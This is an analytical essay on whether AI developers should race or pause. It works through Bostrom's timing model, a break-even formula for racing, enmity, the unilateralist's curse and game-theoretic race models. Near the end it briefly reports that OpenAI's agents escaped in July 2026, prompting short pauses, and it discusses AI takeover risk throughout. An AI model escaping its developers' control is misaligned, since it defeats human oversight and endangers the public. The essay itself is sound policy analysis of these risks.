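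Even modest concern for later generations changes the answer. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% and research that cuts it by 10% a year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. This is the most damaging of the objections on the forum, because it keeps all of Bostrom's other assumptions and requires only a modest sacrifice from people who would still expect to live a thousand years.

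Another reader, Oliver Habryka, objected to the person-affecting view itself. He compared it to the outlook of someone willing to kill anyone to stay alive, and said that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom defended working out what different moral views imply. He also argued that governments put little weight on people who might exist thousands of years from now. Habryka replied that governments plan decades or centuries ahead on climate policy and nuclear waste. Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on those than on benefits for people alive today.

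Governments clearly favour the living, but that doesn't mean they are indifferent to extinction. Habryka suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everybody became infertile but lived out a happy life. He was confident that almost all of them would call it a catastrophe, but Bostrom's models do not count that loss.

Jan Kulveit made a related objection that doesn't depend on giving weight to future people. Many living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and a count of healthy years leaves out those wishes. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view might be only one part of a more plausible ethics. He agreed that people have such wishes, but said that concern for children is a reason to wait and concern for elderly parents is a reason to hurry, and he thinks the two might roughly cancel out. This reply addresses the point about families better than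 the point about the end of the world, which he again set aside for an analysis of extinction risk.

A third group of objections concerned which outcomes the models compare. One reader noted that an AI could leave large numbers of people in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. Others asked why the paper never estimates the chance that medicine will defeat ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom does examine the effect this would have. If the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 when AGI arrived, the best pause would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years in the scenario where AGI exists now and the risk is 50%, or to almost 15 years for people who discount the future less. He replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he saw as another reason to pause as late as possible.

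### When a pause does harm

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, if developers stop too early and learn little, people may refuse to stop again when it would help. Dario Amodei's view of a slowdown changed between 2023 and 2026 in a way that fits this concern.

A pause can also move dangerous work instead of stopping it. Research might continue in secret or in less cooperative countries. If a government exempts national security, AI development might move from civilian companies to the military, with less public oversight and more interest in weapons. An international agreement could lead to cheating, or to conflict when countries accuse each other of it. Strict enforcement would reduce cheating, but the enforcing organisation might become oppressive. And if a short pause held everywhere, it could become permanent, because no developer would be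 left outside it to catch up and force it to end.

One reader replied that most of these are descriptions of failed pauses. The reader argued that controlling large data centres is no harder than controlling nuclear material, and that nuclear controls have not led to a world dictatorship. That is a fair answer to the idea that any effective pause must be tyrannical, but a government deciding whether to attempt a pause has to consider the chance that it will fail. Bostrom gives no probabilities for his 14 dangers, and he accepts that even an unsuccessful campaign might do some good, such as by increasing funding for safety research. The pauses at AI companies in 2026 lasted only days or weeks, so they are little evidence of how dangerous a long one would be.

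### Compute overhang

Bostrom's list includes compute overhang, the computing power that builds up if chips keep improving and factories keep making them during a pause. AI might improve suddenly when the pause ended, leaving society with no experience of the intermediate systems. Better algorithms discovered during the pause would have the same effect.

A longer pause creates a larger compute overhang. If available computing power doubled every year, developers would have about 1.2 times as much after a 3.6-month pause as when they stopped, about 2.5 times as much after 1.3 years, and about 1,000 times as much after ten years. Compute overhang is therefore a much stronger objection to a long moratorium than to the short final pause that Bostrom favours. In his extreme case, a pause lasts until ordinary consumer hardware can run a dangerous AI, by which point nobody can control who builds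 one.

The mechanism is plausible, but Bostrom does not estimate how large the effect would be, and nobody has seen developers resume after years without training larger models. The jump may also be smaller than annual doubling suggests, because AI companies buy many of the most advanced chips and manufacturers would probably build fewer during a long pause. If growth slowed to one doubling every two years, computing power would increase 2.8 times over a three-year pause instead of eight times. The reader who defended pauses also argued that a successful one would stop progress in hardware and algorithms as well as in models. That would prevent the overhang, but it would require much broader controls.

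Governments could also limit how fast developers resume. If the largest permitted training run could only double each year after the pause, developers could not use the accumulated chips all at once. This limit would be hardest to enforce when the stockpile was largest, because a company or country that broke it could immediately gain several years of progress.

Speeding up AI development now may not prevent a sudden jump in capabilities later. Some people think early development would keep progress gradual because it uses the computing power that exists today. But faster progress also attracts investment in chips and data centres, so developers may reach the dangerous stage with more computing power than they otherwise would have.

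## How to compare a better winner with a more dangerous system

Speeding up can make the careful developer more likely to win, but it can also make the winning system more dangerous. Both effects change the total chance of a catastrophe, so a short calculation can compare them. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

### The break-even condition

Let *q*₀ be the careful developer's chance of being first at its present pace, and *q*₁ its chance if it speeds up. The chance of a catastrophe is *pc* if the careful developer is first and *pr* if the rival is. Haste raises these two risks by *dc* and *dr*. At the present pace, the total risk is

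*q*₀ × *pc* + (1 − *q*₀) × *pr*

and with speeding up it is

*q*₁ × (*pc* + *dc*) + (1 − *q*₁) × (*pr* + *dr*)

The second total is lower than the first only if

(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × (*pr* − *pc*) > *q*₁ × *dc* + (1 − *q*₁) × *dr*

The left side is the benefit of a better winner, and the right side is the cost of haste.

Suppose speeding up raises the careful developer's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% if it wins and 40% if its rival does. In 100 such races, the careful developer would win 20 more by speeding up. The risk in those 20 races falls from 40% to 20%, which prevents four catastrophes on average. But speeding up also makes all 100 races more dangerous, including the 50 that the careful developer would have won anyway. If it adds three percentage points to both risks, it causes three extra catastrophes on average, and the total risk still falls, from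 30% to 29%. If it adds five points, the total risk rises to 31%.

A developer that spends more on building without cutting its study time may add almost nothing to its own risk. If the rival doesn't hurry either, nearly any improvement in the developer's odds of finishing first is then worth having. If haste makes only the careful developer's system more dangerous, that system's risk can rise by up to 5.7 percentage points before speeding up does more harm than good.

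These margins are small compared with the uncertainty about the risks, and nobody can tell whether a particular shortcut adds three percentage points to the risk or five. Greenblatt's estimates of the chance of an AI takeover range from 7% to 75%, depending on the time and political support available.

The benefit also shrinks if the rival responds. If the careful developer's chance of winning then rises only to 55%, the gain falls from four points to one.

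The gain is also one point if the careful developer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 70% but the risk is 90% if it wins and 95% if its rival does, because the careful developer is only slightly safer. Still, a high risk does not by itself defeat the argument for racing. Shane Legg preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. If those risks are 60% and 99%, the same rise in the careful developer's chance of winning gives a gain of 7.8 points.

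### Adding enmity

So far, the calculation has treated a rival's success as no worse than the careful developer's own. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes a measure of hostility called enmity, *e*. A team scores 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

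The team's expected loss if a rival wins is therefore *pr* + (1 − *pr*) × *e*, where the second term applies only when the rival's AI works. If both risks are 20% and the enmity is 0.5, the expected loss is 0.6 if the rival wins and 0.2 if the team wins. Raising the team's chance of winning from 50% to 70% then reduces its expected loss by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, on a scale where a certain catastrophe is 1. Without enmity, the increase would make no difference, because the two systems are equally safe.

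Enmity also makes a team care less about the rival's safety. For a hostile team, a disaster caused by the rival is only a little worse than the rival's success, so the last term of the break-even condition becomes (1 − *q*₁) × *dr* × (1 − *e*). The table shows how much extra danger a team would accept for the same shift in odds, if both risks start at 20% and haste raises them equally.

| Enmity | Value of the better odds | Largest rise in risk worth accepting | Resulting risk of catastrophe |
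|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | None | 20% |
| 0.1 | 1.6 points | 1.6 points | 21.6% |
| 0.5 | 8 points | 9.4 points | 29.4% |
| 1 | 16 points | 22.9 points | 42.9% |

A team with an enmity of 1 would more than double the chance of a catastrophe in order to win more often, and by its own values it would be right to do so. This is why Armstrong and colleagues want to reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. In their model, reducing enmity always reduces the risk.

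Some people may have an enmity above 1, meaning that they consider a rival's success worse than a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues leave this case out. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials in an AI race would similarly accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. Someone who took the slogan literally would rather see a rival's AI fail disastrously than work.

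Enmity depends on how bad a catastrophe is as well as on how bad defeat is. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a catastrophe can be many times worse than defeat. If the winner takes everything, the enmity is 1 / (1 + *C*), where *C* is the model's cost of catastrophe. The model's two thresholds for *C*, 1.6 and 8.9, therefore correspond to enmities of about 0.39 and 0.10. Two equally matched countries both race if enmity is above 0.39 and both pause if it is below 0.10. A government can dislike its rival intensely and still have an enmity below 0.10 if it thinks extinction is more than ten times as bad as defeat.

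### What each side assumes

Leopold Aschenbrenner assumes a high enmity because he fears a permanent dictatorship, and he thinks American effort can greatly improve the odds. He also expects a lead to make the American system safer, which makes *dc* negative. If racing lowered the careful developer's risk by two points and raised the rival's by five, the two effects would almost cancel out, leaving nearly all of the original four-point gain.

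Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject both assumptions. They define racing as a willingness to give up some safety for speed, which makes *dc* positive, and they expect a country's racing to make its opponents race too, which keeps *q*₁ close to *q*₀. Katzke and Futerman would add the danger of war. In the original example, the four-point gain would be canceled if the chance of an equally bad war were just over 5%.

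Yudkowsky and Soares put both risks so close to 100% that neither the odds nor enmity matters much. With risks of 90% and 95%, an enmity of 0.5 raises the value of the better odds only from 1 point to 1.5, because the rival probably won't be able to control its AI either. Fear of a hostile winner is therefore a good reason to race only for people who think the winner has a fair chance of keeping control of its AI.

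Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend on how people build it and how societies govern it, and he objects to treating them as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. That is a reason to lower *pc* and *pr* directly instead of trying to change the winner. If both developers in the original example slowed down and each lowered its risk by four points, the total would fall from 30% to 26% with the odds still even. Speeding up could achieve the same reduction only if haste added no danger.

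Bostrom's 97% threshold compares launching a superintelligence with never having one, so it says nothing about which of two developers should win.

The formula also treats the first AI as decisive, so it overstates the value of a win that doesn't stop the rival from launching later. The extra wins from speeding up are likely to be narrow, with the least time left for the careful developer's safety work. The average risk across all its wins may therefore understate the risk in these extra wins.

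### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

A developer may defend its part in a race by saying that somebody else would build the same AI anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did this research but correctly points out that another scientist would take the job, and Glover observed that a hired killer could give the same excuse.

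Anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find the excuse hard to answer. Kagan (2011) explained in *Do I Make a Difference?* that they can condemn an act only if it makes a difference, even when many such acts together do great harm.

But the excuse and the race argument depend on opposite assumptions. If the rival would build an equally dangerous AI and use it equally well, it doesn't matter who wins, and the careful developer has no reason to hurry. If it matters a great deal who wins, the careful developer can't also claim that its own conduct makes no difference, so it has to compare the good it does by winning with the danger it adds by hurrying.

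An AI company also differs from Glover's scientist because it usually adds a competitor to the race. If the scientist refuses the job, another chemist does roughly the same work in his place, whereas existing AI companies usually carry on when a new one enters, with one more rival to worry about. Even if someone else would eventually do the new company's work, they might do it five years later, and those years could matter a great deal for safety research.

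Glover had a separate answer to people who say their contribution is too small to matter. He imagined 100 bandits who each steal a villager's lunch. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager can notice one missing bean, but the villagers still lose their whole lunch. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm.

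*Making No Difference* (Pomona College, 2019) records a class discussion in which the objection came up that a person's share of a harm may still be tiny. Each person in Los Angeles, for example, adds only a little to the smog. The objection has less force when the harm is human extinction. If one of ten developers adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance that all eight billion people die, that developer causes about 24 million deaths on average.

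Glover thought the best reply to the weapons scientist was to look at the side effects of taking the job. The scientist could do something more useful instead. If the scientist takes the job, colleagues who respect them may find weapons research more acceptable, while a refusal on principle might slightly improve the moral climate of science. Some side effects become what Glover called spirals, in which each person's choice makes others more likely to choose the same way, as in a run on a currency. A well-known AI researcher who refuses to race, or who joins a company that is racing, could have this kind of influence.

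Some reluctant scientists are attracted to the idea of taking the job and working slowly to hold the research back. Glover doubted this plan too, because it requires constant deception, and he thought people find it hard to keep such dishonesty out of the rest of their lives.

None of this shows that taking part is always wrong. Glover admitted that the side effects might favour taking the job, for example if the scientist has little influence, a large family and no other prospect of work. He also criticised the principle that evil may come into the world, but not through me, which he called the Solzhenitsyn principle. He thought that people who follow it may avoid personal guilt while leaving others worse off. If speeding up really would reduce the total risk from 30% to 26%, a developer that refused on principle would leave everyone else facing an extra four percentage points of risk.

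People can easily misuse this sort of reasoning. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) describes the worry that people would rationalise terrible behaviour with bad arguments that it makes no difference. A developer that wants to race is similarly tempted to underestimate *dc* and overestimate *pr*. If two developers each believe they are the careful one, both will expect a four-point gain from speeding up. If both then speed up, the odds may stay at 50% while their haste raises the total risk.

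### The unilateralist's curse

Even honest and unselfish developers are likely to act too soon if each can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Each can take a step that affects them all, and each estimates the value of that step with some random error. The step is taken if even one member thinks it is worthwhile, so the decision depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is usually too high.

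In their model, the step has a true value of −1, so nobody should take it, and members' estimates of that value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A single member has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the step is good. The chance that at least one member makes this mistake is about 50% with four members and 82% with ten. This can happen even if nobody is reckless or biased. Rendall and colleagues apply the idea to AI, where the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone.

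In the model, the value of the step is the same no matter who takes it, whereas the race argument depends on that value differing between developers. A careful developer may have good reason to think that its own launch would be safer than a rival's. But some of what developers must estimate is the same for all of them, such as how hard it is to control a superintelligence. The developer most optimistic about this will be the most willing to launch, even if it is no more careful than the others.

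The curse gives some support to the race argument's premise that someone will build advanced AI, because if ten developers could build it, at least one will probably judge it safe enough. But the careful developer should also ask whether its own judgment is the optimistic one.

Joseph Rotblat's experience shows how this can happen in a race. In 1939, Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion, and at first decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he concluded that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues. In Bostrom and colleagues' account, this set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. In terms of the formula, he had misjudged both the rival's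 chance of winning and the danger from his own side.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that when each member of a group can act alone, the members should become less willing to do so. They can share their evidence, defer to a vote or an existing institution, or require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In one version of the model, a lone member should act whenever its estimate is above zero, but each of four members should act only if its estimate is above 1.

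*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that people wrongly assume the unilateralist's curse affects all agents, however they reason. This fits the last remedy, since members who allow for the curse can avoid most of the harm. But they must know roughly how many others could act and trust them to be equally cautious, and a careful developer that raises its own standard does not make its rival do the same.

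*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the claim that acting alone is usually bad. Bostrom and colleagues consider Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They respond to such examples by suggesting that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may once have made extra independence useful. Neither point shows that Ellsberg was wrong. But if a developer wrongly launches a destructive AI, nobody may be left to correct the mistake, so the case for caution is much stronger than it is for a leak.

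The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one member of a group can block a step that needs everyone's agreement. A pause in AI development is such a step if one defector can ruin it. The developer most optimistic about its own AI may then be both the first to launch and the one that prevents a pause.

### Who may impose the risk

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery. A surgical patient can refuse the operation, but an AI developer takes the risk on behalf of everyone, including people who have never heard of the company. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, gives a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future, and thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk. Carlsmith joined Anthropic anyway, to help design the character of its AI, and accepts that the company might one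 day have to leave the race unilaterally.

These views are compatible if the risk will exist whether or not a careful company takes part. If Anthropic's participation lowers everyone's total risk, people who believed the estimates would have reason to agree to it. But they would be relying on estimates from a company that profits by going ahead. Carlsmith faced a similar conflict of interest on a smaller scale when deciding whether to accept shares in Anthropic, since a decision to put safety first could make them worth less. He accepted them for the time being and said he might give them up later.

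People outside the race may also disagree with the developer about what counts as a gain. In the earlier example with equal risks of 20%, a developer with an enmity of 0.5 would accept up to 9.4 percentage points of extra danger. Someone in a third country who cares much less about which side wins, with an enmity of 0.1, would accept only 1.6. If haste adds five points, the developer thinks it has improved the world, but the bystander is worse off. The developer therefore cannot justify its haste by saying it reduced the risk for everyone.

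At present, companies make these decisions themselves. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, said in an interview that he would personally stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he were unsure about its aims, his decision would depend on whether stopping would lead to serious regulation and persuade other companies to stop, or whether people would laugh and the race would continue. Predicting consequences this way is reasonable, but it leaves everyone else's safety to the judgement of a few people inside a company.

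Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, because a single objector could block even a safe and useful AI. A vote is more practical, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that limiting it to those able to act leaves out people who could have acquired the ability but thought it was a bad idea. In AI, the companies would get to vote, while researchers who refused to build such systems would not. Bostrom and colleagues also see a case for including everyone the decision affects and excluding anyone who plans to ignore the result.

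The Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 petition organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific agreement that development will be safe. Carlsmith supports the right kind of global ban but had not signed, mainly because he was unsure how much public support a safe technology should need beyond ordinary democratic decisions. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is strong evidence against any claim that the public has accepted the risk, but people who want everyone to wait can still disagree about whether their own country should wait while a rival carries on.

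## Whether speeding up makes rivals speed up

A developer that speeds up improves its odds of winning only if its rivals don't fully match it. Several formal models predict different responses from rivals, mostly because they make different assumptions about what rivals can see and whether holding back would prevent anything.

### Cutting safety to win

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its chance of avoiding disaster equals its safety level, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. If µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, but if µ is small, a weak team can win by taking fewer precautions.

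Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If a team lowers its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally safe rival, where *s* is the safety level and *e* is the enmity between the teams. But the team also makes its AI more dangerous in the 1/*n* of races that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

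*s* = µ / (*en*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With µ and enmity (*e*) both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of a disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, and the chance of a disaster is zero.

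Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, as each cuts its safety a little in response to the others. Suppose there are two teams, and µ and *e* both equal 1. Under the paper's assumptions, if the first team plans to be completely safe, the other does best with a safety level of about 0.82. The first team's best reply is then about 0.70, the other's is 0.62, and the cuts continue until both teams reach 0.5. Each then has an even chance of winning, as it did when both were completely safe.

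Near the equilibrium, if one team cuts its safety level by ten points, its rival's best response is to cut by only about six. The first team therefore keeps some advantage if its rival responds only once, but loses all of it if the two keep responding to each other.

The model shows how a race can lead every team to take fewer precautions. It can't show whether a careful developer should join a race, because all its teams follow the same rule and none is more careful by nature.

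### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more. The table gives the chance of a disaster when µ is 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
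| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. If it is 0.3 ahead of a rival whose enmity is 1 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, the rival can overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.2. That gives the rival almost a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to certain defeat. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where the rival could overtake only by giving up safety altogether. If the two teams are almost level, the leader can take hardly any precautions.

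When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk. Adding teams can then make the race safer if skill matters a lot, because a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. In the other cases, adding teams never reduces the danger.

The teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot react to what they later see. So these results may not count against the evaluators that Dario Amodei wants inside every frontier company, even though evaluators would help companies learn how close their rivals are.

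### Racing and pacing over time

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can react to each other. At every moment, each company chooses how fast to develop, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. Whenever the more advanced company's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. Until a disaster happens, each company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

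Suppose that developing at full speed adds 40 percentage points to a company's annual profit growth and takes 20 points from its rival's, and that safety research can keep up with development at half that speed. Suppose also that the hazard is constant once capabilities pass the safe level. If both companies race, their profits grow by 20% a year. If both develop at half speed so that safety research keeps up, their profits grow by 10% a year.

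The outcome then depends on the hazard:

- Below 10% a year, the extra growth is worth more than the danger, and the companies cannot sustain pacing.
- Between 10% and 20%, both racing and pacing can last. Each company races if it expects the other to race, but both would be better off pacing.
- Above 20%, constant racing cannot last. Even against a rival that always races, a company in the lead does better by slowing down for a while and letting the rival narrow the gap.

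In the middle range, each company can keep the other slow by threatening to race permanently if the other ever speeds up. A careful developer that expects this response has a strong reason not to speed up, since it would gain only a brief lead and lose the agreement.

Better safety research makes cooperation easier. If safety research could keep up with AI development at three quarters of full speed, a company would give up less growth by pacing, and the limits in the example would fall from 10% and 20% to 5% and 10%.

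Cooperation also fails if the companies start far beyond what safety research can handle, because the leader would have to wait too long for safety to catch up and so keeps racing. The model assumes that both companies know the hazard, while real developers disagree widely about it. A company that believes the hazard is 5% will race even if its rival is sure it is 25%. But Fudenberg and Koh's companies care only about their own profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

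Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a company can build a lead before its rival notices. In the example, if the companies discount future profits by 25% a year and the hazard is 11%, pacing lasts only if neither can hide new capabilities for more than about eight months. If the hazard is 15%, the limit is about four years. Amodei's evaluators would help, since they could report what a company had built before it released anything.

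Information can therefore help by letting a developer catch a rival breaking an agreement, but it does harm if the developer learns from it that a race is close. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, expects both effects in the same race. While every developer is far from finishing, monitoring reassures them that they have time for safety work. Near the end, a developer that sees its rival about to launch may launch an unsafe system first. Inspections would then do the least to stabilise the race when the danger is greatest, unless the loser could also expect a share of the benefits.

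### When one company slows down

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how far rivals would follow a company that slowed down alone. In his main scenario, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they spend half their computing power on this research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is about 6%.

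The racing figures are inputs to the scenario. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the same example, the risk falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan used that figure to set how effective safety research is in the scenario. He assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then calculated how strongly the market would have to reward an early finish for them to choose that share.

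The racing companies in Gan's model accept a month's delay only if it cuts the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. A company that only discounted the future, and ignored the two thirds of the hazard that falls on its rivals, would accept the delay for a cut of 0.75 points. The hope of beating rivals accounts for the difference. This behaviour requires a large reward for speed, with a one-year head start multiplying a company's odds against each rival by 2.5. The model shows what would make companies race this fast, but it is not evidence that they do.

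The 69-month pace is also extreme because it leaves only 0.06% of computing power for capability research. Progress continues only because computing power in the model doubles every six months regardless. If the common rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the risk would still be 47%.

Other inputs change the size of these effects but not their direction. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this stretch of development run from 9 to 18 months, but its slow scenarios last many years. If racing takes 36 months, the common rule takes 84 months and again leaves a risk of about 4%.

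If one company alone adopts the common rule's pace, its two rivals slow down only a little, cutting the share of their computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 35%. The total risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. If the company makes a smaller cut, to 10%, its rivals cut their share to 46% and the risk is still 68%.

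In Gan's model, rivals do not always match a change in speed. When a competitor gets ahead, a company gains less from each month it saves, because it will probably lose anyway. But it also has less to lose in a catastrophe, which makes it more willing to take risks. With two companies, the second effect is always stronger, so a small increase in one company's speed makes the other speed up. With three, this happens only if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what each company keeps whether it wins or not. With four, the prize must be worth more than eight times that amount. Below these levels, a company responds to a faster rival by slowing down.

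In Gan's main scenario the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so rivals don't respond to a very small change. A careful developer therefore can't predict whether its rivals will copy it without knowing how much they value first place.

In Gan's model, adding a competitor makes the others race harder. With two companies, each spends 11% of its computing power on capability research and the risk is 53%. With four, each spends 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk is 81%. This counts against founding another company in order to have a careful one in the race. But all the companies in the model are equally careful, so it leaves out the benefit founders would hope for, that their company would be more careful than the others.

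### Open publication and the White House Accord

Gan finds that complete openness would slow companies as much as the common rule would. If every company published its capability research immediately, they would all reach each stage together, so none could win by hurrying. Each company would also take into account all of the danger its research added to their shared progress.

Scott Alexander feared the opposite, that Dr. Good would publish his discoveries and Dr. Amoral would use them without testing anything. Gan's result doesn't cover that case because all his companies take the same precautions. It also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the same publications. If companies published late or kept some research private, they would have a reason to race again. The result is useful mainly because it shows how much companies rush because they hope to get ahead.

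Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which requires audits but sets no speed limit. He concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from finishing early. The audits could make companies do more safety work. If every company raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. The companies would offset part of that reduction by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%. With safety research at 25% and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

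This prediction assumes that companies set a pace once and keep to it. The companies in Gan's model cannot threaten to speed up if another breaks a promise, so he rules out the kind of cooperation that Fudenberg and Koh describe. The accord might have more effect than he predicts if its outside auditors helped companies see whether the others were holding back, but it does not require anyone to publish their findings.

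### Whether fear of catastrophe slows a race

Tan argues that developers in a race may not hold back at all, even when the possible disaster is so bad that we would expect them to.

Suppose launching an AI costs 1 unit, the AI works with a probability of 80%, and a catastrophe would cost each of two developers 100 units. If a working AI is worth *V* to whoever launches it, a developer that launches first expects

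0.8*V* − 20 − 1

The 20 is its expected loss from a catastrophe. If it lets the rival launch, it gets none of the value but still expects to lose 20, because the catastrophe would hit both of them. Since the expected loss is the same either way, launching first is better whenever *V* is above 1.25.

If neither developer launched, both would get zero. Launching is better than that only if *V* is above 26.25. When *V* is between 1.25 and 26.25, each developer hurries to launch even though it expects to end up worse off than if neither had launched. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If a catastrophe caused a loss of 200 units instead of 100, the upper limit would rise to 51.25 but the lower limit would stay the same, so the developers would still launch at the same values of *V*, with a worse expected result.

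Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about countries because their model differs from Tan's on what happens when one side waits. In Tan's model, the rival launches anyway, at the same risk, so waiting prevents nothing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses still has some chance of winning, and its AI is then safe. For two equally matched countries with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give a pausing country an 18% chance of beating one that races. Its pause therefore lowers the total risk from 15% to about 12%, even if the rival never slows down. The worse a catastrophe would be, the more that reduction is worth, so a country can have enough reason to pause alone if the catastrophe would be bad enough.

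If the pausing country had no chance of winning, the harm from a catastrophe would drop out of Roussel and colleagues' formulas when the rival races, as it does from Tan's. They also allow a joint pause, which removes the danger entirely, whereas Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given because the race has already begun. He acknowledges that in a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, where countries choose before a race starts, restraint can be stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

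Warnings about catastrophe can therefore slow a race only if developers believe that holding back would prevent some of it. Tan predicts that a limited disaster would not slow developers as long as the winner still takes everything. The events of 2026 fit this only loosely, since OpenAI and later Anthropic paused some of their work after OpenAI's agents escaped in July, though only for days or weeks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident could move both companies from racing to pacing if it convinced them that the hazard was higher than they had thought. The calls for a slowdown after the escape are some sign of this.

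Tan's remedies change what the developers stand to win or lose. A developer could forfeit a deposit if it launched without a safety certificate, or a treaty could bind the winner to share its gains. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 49% of the AI's value for both developers to wait as long as their joint interest required. This suggests that Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China some of the benefits would have to be very generous to calm a close race.

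### The developer that trusts itself more

Tan's conclusion changes when a developer thinks it is safer than its rival. If it believes its own AI has an 80% chance of working and the rival's has a 70% chance, it expects to lose 20 units to catastrophe if it launches first and 30 if the rival does. Tan calls the difference of 10 the "saviour premium". Because of it, the developer would launch first even if a working AI were worth nothing to it. A larger loss from a catastrophe now gives the developer more reason to go faster.

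In its simplest form, the race argument is that the developer with the safer AI should launch before its rival. But both developers may believe their own AI is the safer one, and a developer that launches early gives up some of the safety research that made its AI safer.

Katja Grace described the same reasoning in a 2023 essay for Time. She imagined a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore that everybody could reach by walking carefully. One person knows that the ice may break if he sprints, but he thinks Bob might sprint anyway and bets that he can "sprint more carefully than Bob". Grace thought this described AI better than an arms race does. In an ordinary arms race, two countries buy weapons and neither gains an advantage, but a country that got ahead would win. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself, so a country can lose by rushing.

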